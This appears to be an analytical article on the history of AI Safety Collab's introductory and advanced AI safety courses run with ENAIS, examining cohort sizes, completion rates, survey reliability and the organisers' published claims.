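The German report covers courses in winter 2023 and summer 2024. An international version began around the same time. AI Safety Atlas' *AI Safety Courses*, a list kept by the makers of a free online textbook, includes an undated pilot that launched the international programme, followed by a summer 2024 cohort. The pilot may have been the spring course that AI Safety Gothenburg's *AI Safety courses* advertised, but this is a guess, because the advertisement does not mention AI Safety Collab. The spring course had a start date of 26 February, which fits the calendar for 2024. More than 20 groups around the world hosted it, and it offered the same choice of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) or governance.

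ENAIS does not appear to have run these early rounds. AI Safety Atlas labels the pilot "ENAIS / AI Safety Collab", but it may have added ENAIS's name later. The German report, whose first version must have been written after the summer 2024 course, lists ENAIS as a possible partner or funder. It also recommends working with "AI Safety Collab, BlueDot, and ENAIS" to expand abroad, which would be odd wording if ENAIS already owned the course.

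ENAIS was involved in AI Safety Collab by 7 January 2025, when Evander H., gergo and ENAIS (2025) asked groups in *AI Safety Collab 2025* what they wanted from the next round. Evander H. is presumably Evander Hammer, later an operations volunteer for the course. In his own essay that day, Gáspár still wrote about the project as if from outside, saying that "they" had hundreds of alumni, but four days later he wrote in the comments of "us" running it. By the middle of the year, the summer call explicitly described AI Safety Collab as an ENAIS project.

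The takeover therefore seems to have happened gradually in the first half of 2025. Nobody appears to have announced a merger or explained its terms. Most likely, the people already running the course began organising it with ENAIS's director, and ENAIS then became its permanent host.

### A shorter course

Both rounds in 2025 had eight weeks of discussions and an optional four-week project. Participants chose a technical track, based on the Atlas textbook, or a policy track, based on BlueDot's material. The summer round ran from 4 August to 27 October.

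The next round, from 26 January to 1 March 2026, was less than half as long. It had an orientation week and four weeks of discussions, all based on the Atlas material, and the call for organisers mentioned neither a policy track nor a project. ENAIS did not explain the change. A five-week course is easier to fit around a job or exams, and it needs half as many hours from each unpaid facilitator. But it also gives participants half as many meetings to get to know one another, and German participants had rated the sense of community highest.

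Later in 2026, AI Safety Collab took applications for the Better Futures Fellowship, which was for people who already had a background in the field. ENAIS does not seem to have advertised another introductory round that year.

### How many people finish

The German report has the most detailed figures for the course. In the table, "active" means a person attended at least one session, except in spring 2025, when it means the organisers had placed the person in a group. The percentages in the last two rows are calculated from the report's counts.

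| | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 | Spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 118 | 83 | 372 |
| Accepted | Over 95% | 82 | 312 |
| Active | 63 | 60 | 236 |
| Completed | 30 | 38 | Not reported |
| Completed, by track | 15 governance, 15 alignment | 6 governance, 32 alignment | Not reported |
| Projects submitted | Fewer than 5 | 2 | Not reported |
| Completed, as share of active | 48% | 63% | Unknown |
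| Completed, as share of applicants | 25% | 46% | Unknown |

The spring 2025 column covers participants worldwide, not just in Germany. Of the 234 people whose locations the report counts, 32 were in London and 12 in Berlin, with others in places such as Moscow, Bengaluru and Kigali. AI Safety Atlas counts 236 participants in more than 30 countries. AIS Collab Germany compares this round with its summer 2024 cohort and reports roughly fivefold growth, though there were about 4.5 times as many applications and about four times as many active participants. Part of the increase came from counting the whole world instead of one country.

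The report also says that a larger share of accepted people became active, 76% against 73%. This doesn't show a real improvement, because the 76% counts everyone placed in a group, while the 73% counts only people who turned up. Some of the 236 people placed may never have attended.

In January 2025, Evander H. and colleagues advertised a completion rate of 63% "in recent cohorts", and ENAIS repeated the figure in both of that year's calls for organisers. It matches the summer 2024 round, in which 38 of 60 active participants completed the course. If that round is the source, the figure covers only one cohort, since the two German rounds together give 68 out of 123, or 55%. The figure could instead come from international rounds whose results ENAIS has not published.

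Leaving out people who never attended is reasonable for measuring how well the course retains those who try it. But an organiser deciding how many people to recruit needs the share of applicants who finish, which was 46% in one German round and 25% in the other. In winter 2023, 55 of the 118 applicants never came to a session. This is to be expected of a free course that accepts nearly everyone, since applicants lose nothing by changing their minds.

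What participants had to do to finish is unclear. AI Safety Atlas lists common requirements for a certificate, including attendance at 80% of sessions and a final project or equivalent, though these vary between courses. The German programme cannot have required a project, because almost nobody submitted one. About 48% of participants attended the last week of the summer course. If that is a share of the 60 active people, about 29 attended, so at least nine of the 38 who finished missed that week.

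For the five-week course in early 2026, ENAIS and colleagues advertised a completion rate of 54%, again for "recent cohorts". They published the figure before the course began, so it must describe earlier rounds. ENAIS may have started counting everyone placed in a group, including people who never came, so the fall from 63% does not necessarily mean that the course got worse. If 54% of the 236 people in the spring 2025 round finished, that would be about 127 people, nearly twice as many as in the two German rounds combined.

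ENAIS gave a satisfaction score of 8.9 out of 10 in its January 2025 plan and in the calls for that year's spring and summer rounds, but the German report has no overall satisfaction score. It has a score of about 8.9 for "community feeling" in winter 2023. Participants' average rating for whether they would recommend the course was 7.8 that winter and about 7 the following summer. Somebody may have copied the wrong number, or 8.9 may come from another round. In December 2025, ENAIS advertised a satisfaction score of 9.5, and the page for the *Better Futures Fellowship* gives an average recommendation score of 8.97 over eleven rounds, again without the number of responses.

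### Did the course change what people did?

About half of participants in winter 2023 and a quarter in summer 2024 said they would not otherwise have engaged with AI safety. In both rounds, about a quarter planned a related career or were interested in one. These would be excellent results for a free course run largely by volunteers.

These figures come from very few people. About 18 of the 63 active participants answered the winter survey, and about 8 of the 60 answered the summer one. Half of the winter respondents and a quarter of the summer ones said that the course had brought them to the subject, which is around 11 people in two years. The career figure represents six or seven people. In the summer survey, one different answer would have moved a result by more than 12 percentage points. AIS Collab Germany acknowledges that the results are "indicative rather than definitive", but it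 calls the response rates "moderate", which overstates the summer survey's 13%.

People who answer a survey at the end of a course are also likely to be those who enjoyed it. The organisers probably heard from few of those who left after two weeks, who could have explained what was wrong with it.

Even a full set of answers would not show what effect the course had, because people who apply for a course on AI safety are already interested in it and may already have been considering a career in the field. The organisers had rejected almost nobody, so they had no obvious group of similar people who had not taken the course to compare participants with. They could still have asked participants about their career plans at the start and again some months after the end. The German report recommends a follow-up survey after three months, but neither the German team nor ENAIS appears to have published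 one.

ENAIS's later claims are harder to check because they include no numbers. The January 2025 plan mentioned "strong career transition outcomes" and several new local groups, but its link for more information about the programme was marked "TBA". When a reader asked for a link to something from a past round, Gáspár clarified who the programme was for but did not provide one.

Based on the rounds, the German team proposed compulsory exercises and final projects, stricter requirements for certificates, and clearer warnings about the time required. It also wanted to ask when people were free before forming groups. Compulsory work might well reduce the number who finish, but employers would then learn more from a certificate.

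### Have thousands of people taken part?

In the job advertisement, gergo and ENAIS wrote of "thousands of participants", which is hard to reconcile with AI Safety Collab's own later total of more than 1,000. The smaller figure is consistent with the recorded rounds. The three rounds in the German report had 359 active participants in total, from 573 applications. If those three are among the eleven rounds in AI Safety Collab's total, the other eight would need an average of only about 80 people each to reach 1,000, which is plausible.

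The total probably also includes people who joined after the advertisement came out in October 2025. A fair estimate is that about a thousand people took part, and probably closer to half that number finished.

### Courses for people who know the basics

In June 2025, ENAIS launched a more advanced AI policy course, which it described in *Introducing Deep Dive, a 201 AI policy course* (Kambar, Rafael A and ENAIS, 2025). "201" is a university label for a second-level course. Orazbekov, ENAIS's policy lead, wrote the curriculum with Rafael A, a fellow at Talos. They thought people who had finished an introductory course often did not know what to do next and still lacked the knowledge to work on international regulation. They considered using a draft curriculum from the organisation Legal Priorities unchanged, but judged it best suited to American lawyers.

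Deep Dive had eight main weekly sessions, each with two to four hours of reading. The first introduced AI governance, and the second covered the technical problem of controlling AI systems. The next three covered disinformation and cybersecurity, the effects of AI on political institutions, and war. Participants then looked at how societies had governed earlier technologies, compared the approaches of different countries, and ended with international coordination. Groups could add sessions on law, the economy and objections to regulation. Afterwards, participants had about three weeks to write a paper or do another project.

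Kambar and colleagues reported a successful pilot that produced "novel and insightful student papers", but did not say how many people took part or link to the papers. Two weeks later, in *Applications Now Open for Deep Dive*, Kambar, Rafael A and ENAIS (2025) reported more than 80 expressions of interest from possible participants and over a dozen applications from facilitators. They saw this as confirmation of a real need. It was a good response for a specialised course, about as many people as applied for the German introductory course in summer 2024, though many people who express interest in a free course never attend it.

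Applicants were supposed to have completed an introductory course in AI governance. When a reader asked for suggestions, Csabai mentioned AI Safety Collab's policy track that summer. It began on 4 August, about two weeks after Deep Dive was due to start, which was too late to prepare anyone for that round. The next introductory course had no policy track. ENAIS does not seem to have published how many people joined or finished Deep Dive, or to have advertised a second round.

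The Better Futures Fellowship came closer to what the German team had recommended. Lili and colleagues planned five weekly discussions, each preceded by a written exercise, and then four weeks in which every fellow would produce a piece of work, public by default. They wanted fellows who already knew effective altruism or AI safety and could work without an established career path. They would also count it as a success if a fellow concluded that this work did not suit them. That is sensible for a course meant to help people choose a career, but it makes success harder to measure, because a fellow who leaves the subject may have decided carefully or just lost interest. ENAIS scheduled the fellowship to end on 1 November 2026. The fellows' projects should give outsiders more to judge than a completion rate.
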